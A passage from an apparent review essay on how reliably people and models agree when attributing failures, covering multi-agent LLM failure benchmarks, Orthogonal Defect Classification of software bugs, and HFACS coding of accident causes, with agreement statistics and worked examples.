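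This inference goes too far, because an nDCG of 0.44 and an accuracy of 6% are different measurements, and nDCG includes partial credit. Some of the poor results on Who&When also have a simpler cause. The original prompt did not number the steps of the log, and GPT-4o sometimes named a step beyond the end of the run. When Ma and colleagues added step numbers, its accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose from 6% to 21%, against the same single labels. The prompts for MP-Bench number the steps. To show how much the single-answer assumption matters, In and colleagues would need to score the same models, with the same prompt, in both ways.

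MP-Bench also reports that repeated runs of one model disagree about which steps failed, much as the human annotators do, and treats this as further evidence that several answers are valid. But a model that is guessing will also give varied answers.

### The case for one answer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, kept the single label and tried to make it more reliable. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from Magentic-One, a coding agent, and a system that assembles agent teams automatically. Three annotators named the responsible component and the decisive step. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step before the annotators discussed their labels, and they reached unanimous agreement afterward.

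These first-round scores suggest that annotators can often agree on a single step. Chance agreement is low because a run has many steps, so an alpha of 0.64 means that two annotators chose the same step about two thirds of the time, if near misses counted as full disagreements. SymFail's annotators, who also had to find one step, agreed at a similar level. It is unclear how many runs the figure covers. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the traces evenly among the annotators, but alpha requires at least two labels on a trace, so some traces must have gone to more than one person.

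TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, given what each component is supposed to do. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors lets it through, the verifier's step is decisive, because the run was recoverable until then. In the invoice example, the decisive step is the reviewer's step 8 under this definition and the planner's step 2 under the one in Who&When. Two teams using different definitions could therefore blame different agents for the same failure, even if the annotators within each team agreed perfectly.

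The definition leaves room for judgement too. It counts failure as inevitable when every feasible continuation of the run would fail. Few steps before the last would meet this definition if it were read literally, since an agent might always reread its data and notice the gap. So annotators have to decide which component should have caught the error, and a system's design does not always make that clear.

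The annotators' unanimity after discussion is weak evidence that the labels are true, because Chen and colleagues finalised a label only when everyone agreed. Discussion may well have corrected some real mistakes, since a person who overlooked a timeout in a long log will usually change the label when a colleague points it out. But if all three annotators can already see the planner's assumption, the timeout and the missing check, they have no new facts to learn from discussion, and agreement means that some of them have accepted another's view of who should have acted.

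To find out whether annotators changed labels to correct mistakes or to conform, Chen and colleagues could have recorded the reason for each change, or given the disputed traces to a new panel with the same definition. They could also have corrected the labelled steps and rerun the systems, because TraceElephant includes the necessary software. They describe reruns only as part of an automated method, which changes the input at a suspected step and watches the next three steps. They stop after three steps because many failures come from the design of the whole system, so a correct intervention may not make the run succeed. Those runs may have no single step that satisfies the counterfactual condition in Who&When.

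TraceElephant's clearest contribution is the evidence it gives annotators. The logs in Who&When contain what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judge that, from these logs alone, developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures. TraceElephant adds the prompts, the messages and context passed to each agent, tool call results and the system configuration. In the invoice example, the missing check was not the reviewer's mistake if the reviewer never received the invoice count, which these records would show.

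In an experiment with GPT-4o, an agent that could look up individual steps found the decisive one in 30% of runs with full traces, but in only 17% without the inputs and configuration. Its accuracy in naming the component fell less, from 66% to 54%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether people also agree more often when they have full traces. They probably would where the missing inputs had left them guessing, but they could still disagree about which of the three errors in the invoice run caused the failure.

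*Who&When Pro* instead creates failures with a known origin. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, which has produced 12,326 failed runs with labels that do not depend on annotators. The original run succeeded without the injected error, which is a strong reason to accept the injected step as the origin of the failure. But a later agent might have been able to catch the error, so another step could be decisive under TraceElephant's rule. Injected errors may also be easier to distinguish from the rest of a run than mistakes agents make on their own.

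### When the position gives the answer away

A consistent label may also contain very little information. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested how well the decisive step can be predicted without reading the run. Their agents handled airline and retail customer requests. Always choosing the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time in three of five sets of failed runs, and 15% and 41% of the time in the other two.

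The reason is how they assigned the labels. They used replay to find the earliest database change that made the correct result impossible to reach. Most failed agents never made such a change. They gave up, and by convention the label for these runs went to the point where the agent handed the customer to a human or last used a tool, which is usually at or near the end. In a larger set of 596 failures by one model, replay identified a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). When Naagarajan and Streif considered only failures with a step confirmed by replay, the labels moved towards the middle of the run and the positional rules did little better than chance.

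A language model that judged the same runs often disagreed with the labels because its instructions did not state the labelling convention. Naagarajan and Streif added one sentence saying that the decisive step in an abandoned task is the point of giving up. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy at finding the labelled step then rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. The model's ability to read traces had not changed, so much of its apparent error was a disagreement about what "decisive" meant.

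Replay detects only changes that put the goal out of reach, so 11.1% is not the share of failures that have a cause. If an agent misreads the refund policy at step 3 and gives up at step 12, the goal is still reachable, and the replay test finds no decisive step. Under the Who&When definition, step 3 would be decisive if reading the policy correctly would have led to success.

A step's position predicts the labels much less well in Who&When. Always choosing the last step is right in 12% of the Magentic-One runs, and always choosing the first is right in 16% of the other runs. The best published methods reach 28% and 52%, so they must be using the content of the runs. The highest accuracy that the creators of Who&When reported earlier for GPT-4o on the Magentic-One runs was 8.8%, which is lower than always choosing the last step. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method exceeds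 the best rule based only on position.

Agreement between annotators needs the same comparison, because kappa would not reveal the problem. Two annotators who both labelled the step where the agent gave up would agree on almost every retail run. The last step's number varies with the length of the run, so expected chance agreement would be low and kappa would be close to 1, even if neither annotator knew why the agent gave up.

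## Orthogonal Defect Classification: agreement on types of software bug

Software developers had similar trouble identifying causes long before anyone labelled agent traces. A programmer who has just fixed a bug knows what she changed, but she can often only guess which stage of development introduced the mistake. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) therefore proposed a method, developed at IBM and usually called ODC, in which programmers record only the kind of change and analysts infer the faulty stage from the pattern across many bugs. This should make agreement easier, because programmers don't have to give an opinion about the cause. The evidence is mixed, since inspectors have agreed well before any fix existed, while students have agreed poorly even when they could see the fix.

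### A label taken from the repair

ODC calls a bug a defect and describes it by several attributes. The trigger is the condition that brought the defect to the surface, such as a heavy workload, recovery from a crash or a new hardware platform. The defect type is the nature of the correction, and the 1992 version has eight:

| Defect type | What the programmer corrected |
|---|---|
| Function | A major capability, a product or user interface, or a global data structure, through a formal design change |
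| Algorithm | The efficiency or correctness of a task, by rewriting an algorithm or local data structure without a design change |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as those that set initial values |
| Checking | Missing or faulty validation of data before use |
| Interface | Communication with other components, such as the parameters of a call |
| Timing/serialization | The management of shared or real-time resources |
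| Build/package/merge | Mistakes in libraries, version control or the management of changes |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |

The programmer also notes whether something was missing or incorrect. "Orthogonal" means the types must not overlap, so each defect has exactly one type. Together, the types must also cover every development stage the analysts want to draw conclusions about. Chillarege and colleagues expected a small set of distinct types to leave little room for confusion.

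ODC's designers rejected asking programmers directly where a defect was injected, because programmers would have to step back from their work and conjecture. They considered a classification based on such answers a good opinion survey but not a measurement. Li and colleagues' rule for agent workflows, which favours the stage where the defect entered, requires the kind of judgement that ODC avoids, and so does the search for a decisive step. ODC's drawback is that someone has to work out which defect types point to which stages, and then calibrate the expected numbers for each development process.

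### What the mix of types should reveal

A function defect points to a problem in the high-level design, no matter when a tester finds it, while a timing defect points to one in the low-level design. In a healthy project, the team should therefore find most function defects early and few during system test, when it tries out the complete product. If function defects still make up a large share of the defects found in system test, the team should review the design again instead of simply testing more.

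Chillarege and colleagues tried this on an IBM component that they knew had gone badly in development. In the last six months or so, the number of defects almost doubled and function defects grew to nearly half of the total, which suggested a problem with the design. The trial shows that the defect types could have given a warning, but because the component was chosen for its known problems, it doesn't show how often they would give a false one.

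When researchers sorted a class of memory corruption errors in the MVS operating system by trigger, boundary conditions accounted for the largest share and timing for only 12.4%. IBM engineers had commonly believed that timing was the main trigger. The result made code inspection more worthwhile than testing on more hardware.

In another project, design reviewers had found no interface defects by considering compatibility with other products, even though the product depended heavily on several. This suggested that either the design was excellent or the review was poor. The reviewers turned out to lack experience with the other products, and the team held a second review. The labels had given the team a reason to suspect the review, and that suspicion could be checked independently. Agreement scores don't provide this kind of evidence for the categories.

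The reported mix of defect types is only as accurate as the labels. Suppose a team finds 100 defects in system test, of which 10 are function defects, which require a design change, and 40 are algorithm defects. If the team mislabels a quarter of the algorithm defects as function defects, it will report 20 function defects, twice the true number, and may revisit a sound design.

### Classifying one bug

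Suppose an ordinary program, with no language model in it, makes the invoice mistake. It reads the first forty rows from the database, ignores the marker for further pages and reports a total that is too low. An engineer could classify the defect in four steps:

1. She identifies the trigger. The program worked for every month with forty invoices or fewer and failed when March had 52, so the trigger is a boundary condition.
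2. She describes the fix, a loop that requests another page for as long as the marker is present.
3. She rules out function, because the fix needed no design change, and also timing, build and documentation.
4. She chooses algorithm, because she rewrote the way the program computes the total.

A colleague might accept the first three steps but choose checking, since the program used the data without examining the marker. IBM's later definition of checking, reproduced by Falessi and Cantone (2006) in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, supports this choice because it covers missing validation, including checks that may require extra code, such as a loop. A third engineer, looking at the same fix as the other two, could argue for interface because the program mishandled the way another component returns its results.

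The type also depends on which fix the engineer chooses. The same mistake would have been an assignment defect if she had raised the page size from 40 to 1,000, or a function defect if she had asked for a redesign in which the database computes the totals. This is acceptable for ODC's purpose, because the analysts want to know what kind of work the project still needs, but the type does not describe the mistake alone.

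Freimut, Denger and Ketterer (2005), in *An Industrial Case Study of Implementing and Validating Defect Classification*, explain that developers can choose a defect's type almost objectively because they know what they have just done. That argument applies to the person who made the repair, but a second engineer who reads the change later has to infer its purpose, much as an annotator infers an agent's reasons from a trace.

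### Inspectors who agreed before the fix

When El Emam and Wieczorek wrote *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (1998), they knew of no earlier systematic test of whether different people would give a defect the same type. They used real code inspections at a German company developing a data-mining program. Two inspectors read the code separately and recorded each defect's location, description and type, then met to agree on a final list. Three inspectors, working in two different pairs, logged 605 defects.

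| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Defects on the final list | 432 | 173 |
| Defects that both inspectors had found | 99 | 41 |
| κ for defect type | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| κ after merging "assignment" and "data" | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Given how often each type occurred, these scores mean that the first pair disagreed on roughly 25 of their 99 shared defects and the second pair on about 4 of 41. The difference between the pairs is slight, since three or four more disagreements would have lowered the second pair's kappa to the first pair's. About two thirds of the second pair's shared defects were documentation defects, such as missing comments, which are probably among the easier types to recognise.

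The project adapted ODC by dropping the algorithm and timing types and adding several others, including one for data. The definitions of data and assignment defects both mention declarations, which explains why developers said they sometimes found the two hard to tell apart. Merging two types can never lower percent agreement, but it raises kappa only if the annotators confused those two unusually often. The first pair's kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.73 after merging, which is good evidence that the problem lies in the categories. El Emam and Wieczorek recommend either merging the types or defining the boundary between them more clearly. Merging is simpler, but it would be a poor choice if the two kinds of defect called for different preventive measures.

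The scores cover only defects that both inspectors found, fewer than a quarter of the total. El Emam and Wieczorek used a simulation to estimate agreement on the rest. For each defect that an inspector missed, they drew a label at random, based on how that inspector had labelled other defects with the same final type. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average kappa was 0.80 for the first pair and 0.76 for the second, and it almost never fell below 0.6. The simulation assumes that inspectors would have labelled the missed defects as consistently as the ones they found, which is optimistic if defects that are easy to overlook are also hard to describe.

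The inspectors also had the advantage of working on a small project and settling the type of every defect at their meetings, which gave them many chances to learn each other's habits, as MAST's annotators did. In 2004, Kennet Henningsson and Claes Wohlin asked eight people to use another variant of ODC to label thirty defects from a repository. All eight had at least a master's degree but little experience of classifying defects. According to Falessi and Cantone, the results suggested that the labels were partly subjective.

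### Students who saw the fix

Falessi and Cantone wrote 24 short pieces of code, each with one deliberate defect and comments showing how to fix it. The German inspectors had no such corrections to work from. After six hours of training, 112 second-year students classified the defects using six ODC types. Two students gave such unusual answers that Falessi and Cantone excluded their data.

On average, 69% of the students chose the most common label for a defect, but agreement depended strongly on the examples they had seen in training. When training had included no example of that kind of defect, 54% chose the most common label, and two randomly chosen students disagreed about 60% of the time. When it had included two or more, 89% chose the most common label, and pairs disagreed 17% of the time. If the students used all six types about equally often, these disagreement rates correspond to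 kappas of roughly 0.28 and 0.80.

The same students produced both results, so general carelessness cannot explain the difference. The written definitions were probably not enough on their own, and the examples supplied what was missing, as they may have done for MAST's automated judge. But the students may have recognised defects that looked like ones from the lectures without understanding the types any better. The defects with examples also differed from those without, and some may have been harder than others.

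| Most common label | Students who chose it | Pairs who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 83% | 28% |
| Relationship (added in a later version of ODC) | 82% | 29% |
| Assignment | 77% | 39% |
| Function | 75% | 34% |
| Interface | 54% | 60% |
| Algorithm | 48% | 65% |

Falessi and Cantone caution against comparing the types directly, because the training did not cover them equally. The pattern of confusion is more informative. When checking was the most common label, 95% of answers were either checking or algorithm, the two types that divided the engineers in the invoice example. Henningsson and Wohlin had found confusion between the same two types. Students also often chose interface for defects that most of their classmates called relationship.

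The students rarely noticed that a case was difficult. When in doubt, they could leave a defect unlabelled or give it two types, but they gave exactly one type 97% of the time. Single labels that differed from the most common one were ten times as frequent as blank and double answers combined. Falessi and Cantone use the 97% as their measure of orthogonality, but it measures only how often a student found a single type that seemed to fit. If half the students had confidently chosen algorithm and the other half checking, the measure would have been 100%.

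These studies differ in too many ways to isolate one reason for their different results. The inspectors had practised on their own project, while the students saw unfamiliar fragments. The set of categories also matters. In *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects*, Vetro’, Zazworka and colleagues (2012) had six people classify 78 defects by the quality each one harmed, such as usability or reliability. The six were more consistent with six broad qualities than with 22 narrower ones. Vetro’ and colleagues warn that a scheme with few classes may achieve high agreement and still miss what users care about.

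Freimut and colleagues blame some poor results on companies' own schemes, whose values overlap or mean little, and they quote the complaint "to me everything is a logic defect". For a Bosch division that makes engine control units, they built a scheme from interviews with its developers, illustrated each value with an example from the company, and report good reliability. Their approach makes a codebook easier to apply within one company but makes the results harder to compare with those from elsewhere.

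### Bug reports that were not about bugs

People can also disagree about whether something is a bug at all. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, reread 7,401 resolved reports from five open-source Java projects. They used written rules to classify each report by the work that resolved it. By these rules, 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs were something else, such as feature requests, improvements or documentation fixes.

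Herzig classified all the reports, and Just, without seeing the new labels, then classified the 3,093 that Herzig considered misfiled. They differed on 340, or 11%, so their agreement was 89%, not the 94% that the paper gives. Just's reading was not fully independent, because he received only reports whose original label Herzig had rejected. Nobody checked the reports that Herzig had left unchanged, so the paper treats its misfiling rates as lower bounds.

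Several of the explanations for low agreement seem to apply here. Annotation errors arise because many trackers label a new report as a bug by default, and developers seldom correct the label after solving the problem. Other mistakes came from missing categories. The tracker Bugzilla offered little besides "bug" and "feature request", so reporters had no better place to put a documentation problem. In the two projects that used Bugzilla, 57% and 60% of the feature requests were misfiled, compared with between 0% and 9% in the three that used Jira, which has more categories.

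Herzig and colleagues suspect the main reason is that users and developers see bugs differently. One user of the data-storage project Jackrabbit filed a bug report saying that fetching data from an Oracle database could use too much memory. Herzig and colleagues reclassified it as an improvement, because the program contained no defect and the developers had solved the problem with a more efficient algorithm. But a user whose server has run out of memory has good reason to call this a bug, and under the rules memory problems are bugs if a defect causes them. Reading the report more carefully would not settle the matter, because the user uses the label to get the problem solved, and the researcher uses it to find out where the code was wrong.

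The difference matters for the many studies that predict which files are likely to contain bugs by counting past bug reports. After the relabelling, an average of 39% of the files marked as defective turned out never to have had a bug. Among the 10% of files with the most bug reports, between 16% and 40% did not belong there. A model trained on the original labels would partly predict which files change often. However, Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that no clear definition separates features from improvements, and that other rules would give a figure other than 33.8%.

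### Faults in agent software

The same problem arises in the software that connects agents to their tools. Much of it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that provides tools or data to AI applications. If the server for the accounts database had dropped the line about further rows, the agent in the invoice trace would not have seen it, and the fault would be an ordinary bug.

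Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, collected 8,304 closed reports from 279 projects on GitHub. They did not rely on GitHub's labels, because these are optional and each project can invent its own. Two of them independently sorted 40 reports into bugs, feature requests, questions and others, with a kappa of 0.75. Even with only four broad categories, they did not always agree on what was a bug.

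After settling their differences, they used the 40 reports to choose a language model to sort the rest. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini tied as the most accurate of nine candidates, at 77%. Both are small models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. The test was also too small to rank the candidates reliably, since the gap between the best and the worst was about five reports.

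Taraghi and colleagues then grouped similar bug reports, found 407 that concerned MCP itself, and sorted these by hand into five main categories of fault. They also surveyed people who work with MCP, who confirmed that all five categories occur in practice. The responses are useful evidence from outside the research team that the categories are real, but they don't show that two practitioners would put the same fault in the same category.

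Failures in which an agent writes faulty code fall between software bugs and agent behaviour. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 failed attempts by AI tools to write a test that reproduces a reported bug. Two people labelled every failure, and a third settled disagreements. Some of the categories describe the code, such as "Incorrect Assertion", where the test checks the wrong thing. Others describe what the tool failed to understand, such as "Misunderstanding Edge Case Logic". Misunderstanding an edge case may well lead a tool to write an incorrect assertion, so both labels can apply to the same test.

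One of their examples shows how similar even the code categories are to each other. A generated test crashed because it never created the database table it needed. The label is "Wrong API Call", meaning an incorrect interaction with an external library. "Incorrect Input/Mock", for tests that do not set up the conditions needed to reproduce the bug, would also be reasonable. Classifying the failure by what the programmer changed, as in ODC, would give a clear answer about the code (someone added a command to create the table), but it would not reveal why the tool had left the command out.

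### Does a known fix explain the agreement?

Published agreement scores are not consistently higher for bugs than for agent behaviour, even though a bug usually ends with a fix that everyone can inspect. The bug studies' scores of 0.66, 0.75 and 0.82 are close to those for three of SymFail's four categories and to Li and colleagues' scores for workflow failures, and the scores from MAST's later rounds were as high or higher. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different numbers of categories.

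The evidence that knowing the fix produces agreement is also weak. El Emam and Wieczorek's inspectors chose their labels before anyone had corrected the code, and their agreement scores were 0.66 and 0.82. Falessi and Cantone's students could see every fix, but they disagreed more than half the time when their training had not included similar examples. A fix shows what someone changed, but annotators can still disagree when two defect types both describe that change.

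A better explanation for the high scores in the inspection study is that kappa left out the inspectors' disagreements about what counted as a defect. It covered only defects that both inspectors had already found, which were 23% and 24% of those on the final lists. The MP-Bench figures from In and colleagues imply that, of the agent steps that either of two annotators marked as mistaken, both marked about 31%. The software inspectors overlapped even less, partly because they specialised in different kinds of defect. MP-Bench's annotators might also have looked much more reliable if they had named the type of mistake only at steps they had all marked.

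A fix may still help when engineers disagree about facts. If the engineers in the invoice example did not know whether the database or the program had dropped the second page, they could find out from a correction that solved the problem. Agent developers seldom have such clear evidence, because a rerun can succeed by luck. Researchers could measure how much a fix helps by giving two groups of engineers the same defects and codebook and showing the corrections to only one group. None of these agreement studies made that comparison.

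## HFACS and AI incident databases: agreement on the causes of accidents

Engineers can usually test the code change that fixes a software defect, but nobody can rerun an accident to check the causes given in an investigation report. Safety researchers have classified the causes in such reports for decades, often with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed for military aviation. HFACS researchers have also asked coders to label the same causes twice, which the studies of agents and software bugs did not do. The results suggest that much of the disagreement between coders comes from categories that individual coders cannot apply consistently either.

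### From an accident report to a code

HFACS builds on the "Swiss cheese" model of the psychologist James Reason, who compared an organisation's defences to slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. Wiegmann and Shappell gave the holes names so that investigators could count them. The result has four levels and 19 categories:

| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
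| Unsafe acts | Skill-based error, decision error, perceptual error, routine violation, exceptional violation |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Physical environment, technological environment, adverse mental state, adverse physiological state, physical or mental limitations, communication and planning, fitness for duty |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violation |
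| Organisational influences | Resource management, organisational climate, organisational process |

The 2008 sinking of the fishing vessel *Katmai* off Alaska shows how a coder assigns these categories from a report. US investigators recorded winds of 60 to 70 knots and waves of 20 to 30 feet, and found that the captain had kept fishing despite the ship's exposed position and forecasts of severe weather.

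1. The coder lists the causal factors in the report, here the storm and the captain's choice.
2. She assigns each one to a level. The storm is a precondition and the choice is an unsafe act.
3. She picks a category within the level. The storm belongs under physical environment. The choice is a decision error, because the captain carried out a deliberate plan that was wrong for the situation.

A second coder could accept the code for the storm but object to the other code, because the captain was also the crew's supervisor and "planned inappropriate operations" covers supervisors who expose workers to unacceptable risk. A third might ask whether the ship's owner had pressured the captain to stay out, which would be an organisational influence, but could not code this if the report does not mention the owner.

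### Agreement between coders

*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, a doctoral thesis by Ergai (2013), used the largest group of coders. After a two-day course, 125 safety professionals sorted 95 one-sentence causes from real accidents into the 19 categories, and 59 of them repeated the task two weeks later. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) later turned the thesis into a journal article.

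| | Four levels | 19 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Two different coders: percent agreement | 84.8% | 68.7% |
| Two different coders: Krippendorff's α | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Same coder after two weeks: percent agreement | 90.2% | 78.5% |
| Same coder after two weeks: average α | 0.87 | 0.77 |

These scores probably overstate how well coders agree when using HFACS. The coders did not have to find the causes themselves, so the study, like the German code inspection study, did not measure disagreement about what counts as a cause. Ergai also chose five statements for each category, tested them on ten students, and rewrote those that many students misclassified or found ambiguous. Real reports contain many sentences that are just as hard to classify as the ones Ergai rewrote.

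Military air traffic controllers agreed much less. In a 2010 study by Olsen and Shorrock, which Ergai summarises, eleven controllers coded two incident reports with an Australian defence version of HFACS and agreed on 39.9% of the categories. The controllers had to find the causes in the reports themselves, but this is unlikely to explain the whole 29-point gap. Ross, Wallace and Davies (2004), in *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability*, put the usual drop in agreement from working with full reports at about 10%, according to Ergai.

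In a second trial, Olsen (2011, *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*) used the original HFACS and marked the causes in 14 reports beforehand. Four controllers still agreed on only 36.1% of the categories, and three human factors specialists on 34.5%. (Another journal also published the paper and later retracted its version.) Expertise in human factors evidently didn't help. Training may have helped Ergai's coders, who had attended a course, while Olsen's had taught themselves from a workbook. But the two studies also used different material, and nobody has given both groups the same reports.

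Wiegmann and Shappell's own teams have reported higher scores. In early tests on military accidents, kappa rose from between 0.65 and 0.70 to above 0.9 as the developers refined their definitions, much as it did for MAST. Their largest study, with five raters and more than 6,000 causal factors from general aviation, had an average kappa of 0.72. *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Scores were higher where coders had more training and where researchers had changed the original framework less.

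Two of the three reviewers had invented the framework. Burnham, of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that the data were insufficient to support their conclusion. He added that in October 2015 the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because the US Defense Department's version of HFACS was unreliable. That version adds a layer of finer codes, so his example also fits the reviewers' view that modifying the framework lowers agreement. The Air Force's decision is still a rare case of an organisation giving up a classification because people could not apply it consistently.

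### The same coder, two weeks later

Having coders classify the same cases more than once helps separate the explanations for disagreement. Two coders with firm but different views about blame should disagree with each other but repeat their own answers. Coders who read carelessly, or who find two categories equally suitable, should contradict themselves as well as each other.

In Ergai's study, two coders disagreed on 31% of the statements, and a coder changed her own answer on 22%. If all coders had wavered between categories in the same way, the two figures would be equal. Stable differences between people therefore seem to add only about nine or ten percentage points, and roughly two thirds of the disagreement could come from coders' own inconsistency. This estimate is rough because some coders may have remembered their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they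 were, and the 59 who returned may have been more careful than the rest.

The Australian controllers were even less consistent over time. When four of them recoded five reports after at least four months, they repeated between 36% and 46% of their own category choices, hardly better than the 39.9% agreement between different controllers. The sample is too small to prove much, but it gives no sign that the controllers disagreed because each had a settled view of the incidents.

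Inconsistency alone could still mean carelessness, and some coders did seem to have more trouble than others. One of Ergai's coders repeated 94 of 95 answers and another only 54. But the trouble was also concentrated in particular categories:

| Category | α between coders | α for the same coder |
|---|---|---|
| Decision error | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Planned inappropriate operations | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Inadequate supervision | 0.51 | 0.66 |
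| Supervisory violation | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Skill-based error | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Organisational climate | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Physical environment | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The first five rows are the five weakest categories on both measures, probably because their definitions are hard to tell apart. General carelessness is a less likely cause, since it would have lowered the scores for the physical environment too. To distinguish a skill-based error, which happens with little conscious thought, from a decision error, which is a deliberate choice that turns out badly, the coder has to know how much the worker was thinking at the time. The other three weak categories are among the four supervision categories, and assigning a tired crew to a night shift could fit any of the three.

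The answers to individual statements show that disagreement also has other causes. In one statement, a forklift tipped over because the driver underestimated a container's weight. Of the 125 coders, 72.8% called this a perceptual error, 20% a decision error and 7.2% a skill-based error. The statement does not explain how the driver judged the weight. The error was perceptual if he misjudged it by eye, but it was a decision error if he had a figure for the weight and planned badly. More training would not help coders settle this without that missing information.

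In another statement, a shift supervisor was "mentally tired" after two shifts, and 11.2% of coders chose the category for physiological states. Ergai suspects that they overlooked the word "mentally", which would make their choice an ordinary annotation error.

Some disagreement arose because coders had to choose a single code. In one statement, an electrical operator, distracted by a noise from outside, forgot to take readings from a transformer. The coders split between skill-based error (44%), physical environment (30.4%) and adverse mental state (21.6%), which describe the forgetting, the noise and the distraction respectively. Ergai identified three such compound statements, but removing them raised α for the categories only from 0.67 to 0.68, so they had little effect on the overall score.

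### Percent agreement, kappa and the level of detail

Safety researchers also disagree about how to measure agreement between coders. According to Ergai, Wallace and Ross consider 70% agreement a reasonable minimum in *Beyond Human Error* (2006), a book based on research in the rail, nuclear and defence industries. Ross and colleagues define reliability as the consensus that coders can reach, and list the use of coefficients that correct for chance among the main problems in measuring it. The argument against this correction is that a trained coder who picks one code from a long list is not guessing. Ergai takes the more common view that percent agreement is insufficient on its own, because some matches would occur by chance.

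Correcting for chance makes little difference when coders must choose one of 19 categories. Ergai's figures imply a chance agreement of about 5%, so 68.7% agreement becomes an α of 0.67. The choice of threshold matters more, because 68.7% narrowly misses the 70% minimum, while 0.67 just reaches Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667.

Correcting for chance agreement is essential when researchers report agreement on each category separately, because coders easily agree that a rare category does not apply. In a study of 523 Taiwanese air force accidents that Ergai cites, agreement ranged from 72% to 96%, while kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83. Percent agreement alone would be a poor guide to the weak categories. Researchers can reasonably report it for the choice among all categories, where it is easy to interpret, and add kappa for each category.

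Agreement is higher at the coarser level of classification, partly because two coders who agree on a category necessarily agree on its level. Percent agreement therefore cannot fall when researchers count only levels. Kappa and α can fall, but in Ergai's data α rose from 0.67 to 0.79, which means that coders tended to confuse categories within the same level. About half of their disagreements were of this kind, compared with about 23% if mistakes were random.

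The other half of the disagreements crossed levels. These are more serious because they change whether the analysis attributes the accident to the worker, the supervisor or the company.

Finer codes lower agreement further. *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense ...* (O'Connor, 2008) tested the version with the extra layer on 123 students at a naval school of aviation safety. Agreement was between 53% and 99% for the categories but only 24% to 43% for the finer codes. *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, a study of guided outdoor activities, likewise found that risk managers had trouble choosing codes at the second and third levels of detail.

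An organisation could respond by using only the four levels, but "unsafe act" is too broad to suggest a remedy. A checklist may prevent a worker from forgetting a step, but it will do little about one who deliberately ignores the rules.

### Where the search for causes stops

Coders can only classify the causes that an investigator has written down. Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigation needs what the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called a stop rule, whether or not anyone states it. He argued that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar event that seems to explain the accident and that they know how to remedy. The stopping point therefore depends on the investigator as well as the accident. Searching for one decisive step in an agent trace has the same difficulty.

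Coders can disagree about the cause even when classifying a single sentence. One of Ergai's statements describes a technical worker who lacks the skills the job requires. Half of the coders (50.4%) chose physical or mental limitations, which Ergai considers correct. Another 16% chose resource management and 15.2% inadequate supervision, apparently because somebody had hired the worker or failed to train him. Ergai attributes these answers to poor coder training, since coders should classify the literal statement and not an earlier event. That rule is sensible for a coding exercise, but in an investigation the minority's question about who put an unqualified person in the job may well be more useful.

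Stop rules also affect the totals. Ergai notes that investigators often neglect the upper two levels, so most HFACS studies find few causes there. But Aas's 2008 study of offshore accidents in Norway found at least one organisational factor in 74% of cases and placed only 4% at the level of unsafe acts. It seems more likely that the investigators looked further up the organisation than that the accidents themselves were different, because it is hard to imagine that so few offshore accidents involved a worker's mistake.

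In 2009, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel traced this effect to the instructions that investigators receive. They analysed eight investigation manuals and found that each was based on an assumed model of how accidents happen, which determined what kinds of cause an investigator would look for. They summed this up as "what you look for is what you find". Because they studied manuals and did not have different teams investigate the same accident, their evidence does not show how large the effect is. Still, agreement among people with the same manual is weak evidence that they have found the right causes, since they will all leave out staffing, for example, if the manual doesn't mention it.

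Choosing a taxonomy with higher levels does not entirely solve this. Sidney Dekker, a critic of the idea of human error, objected in 2001 that HFACS does not explain why an operator made a mistake and only moves the error further up the organisation. "Inadequate supervision" needs explaining as much as the mistake it supposedly caused. Wallace and Ross argue more broadly that a focus on human error leads safety researchers to ignore social factors and the system as a whole.

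### Why investigators classify anyway

The main reply is a practical one, that an organisation with hundreds of accident reports cannot compare them without a common set of terms. A narrative that explains one accident well is of little help in counting. Ergai's review shows that researchers have often applied HFACS to existing accident databases, where it only groups causes that investigators have already recorded. In such studies, HFACS is not the reason that causes were missed in the original investigations.

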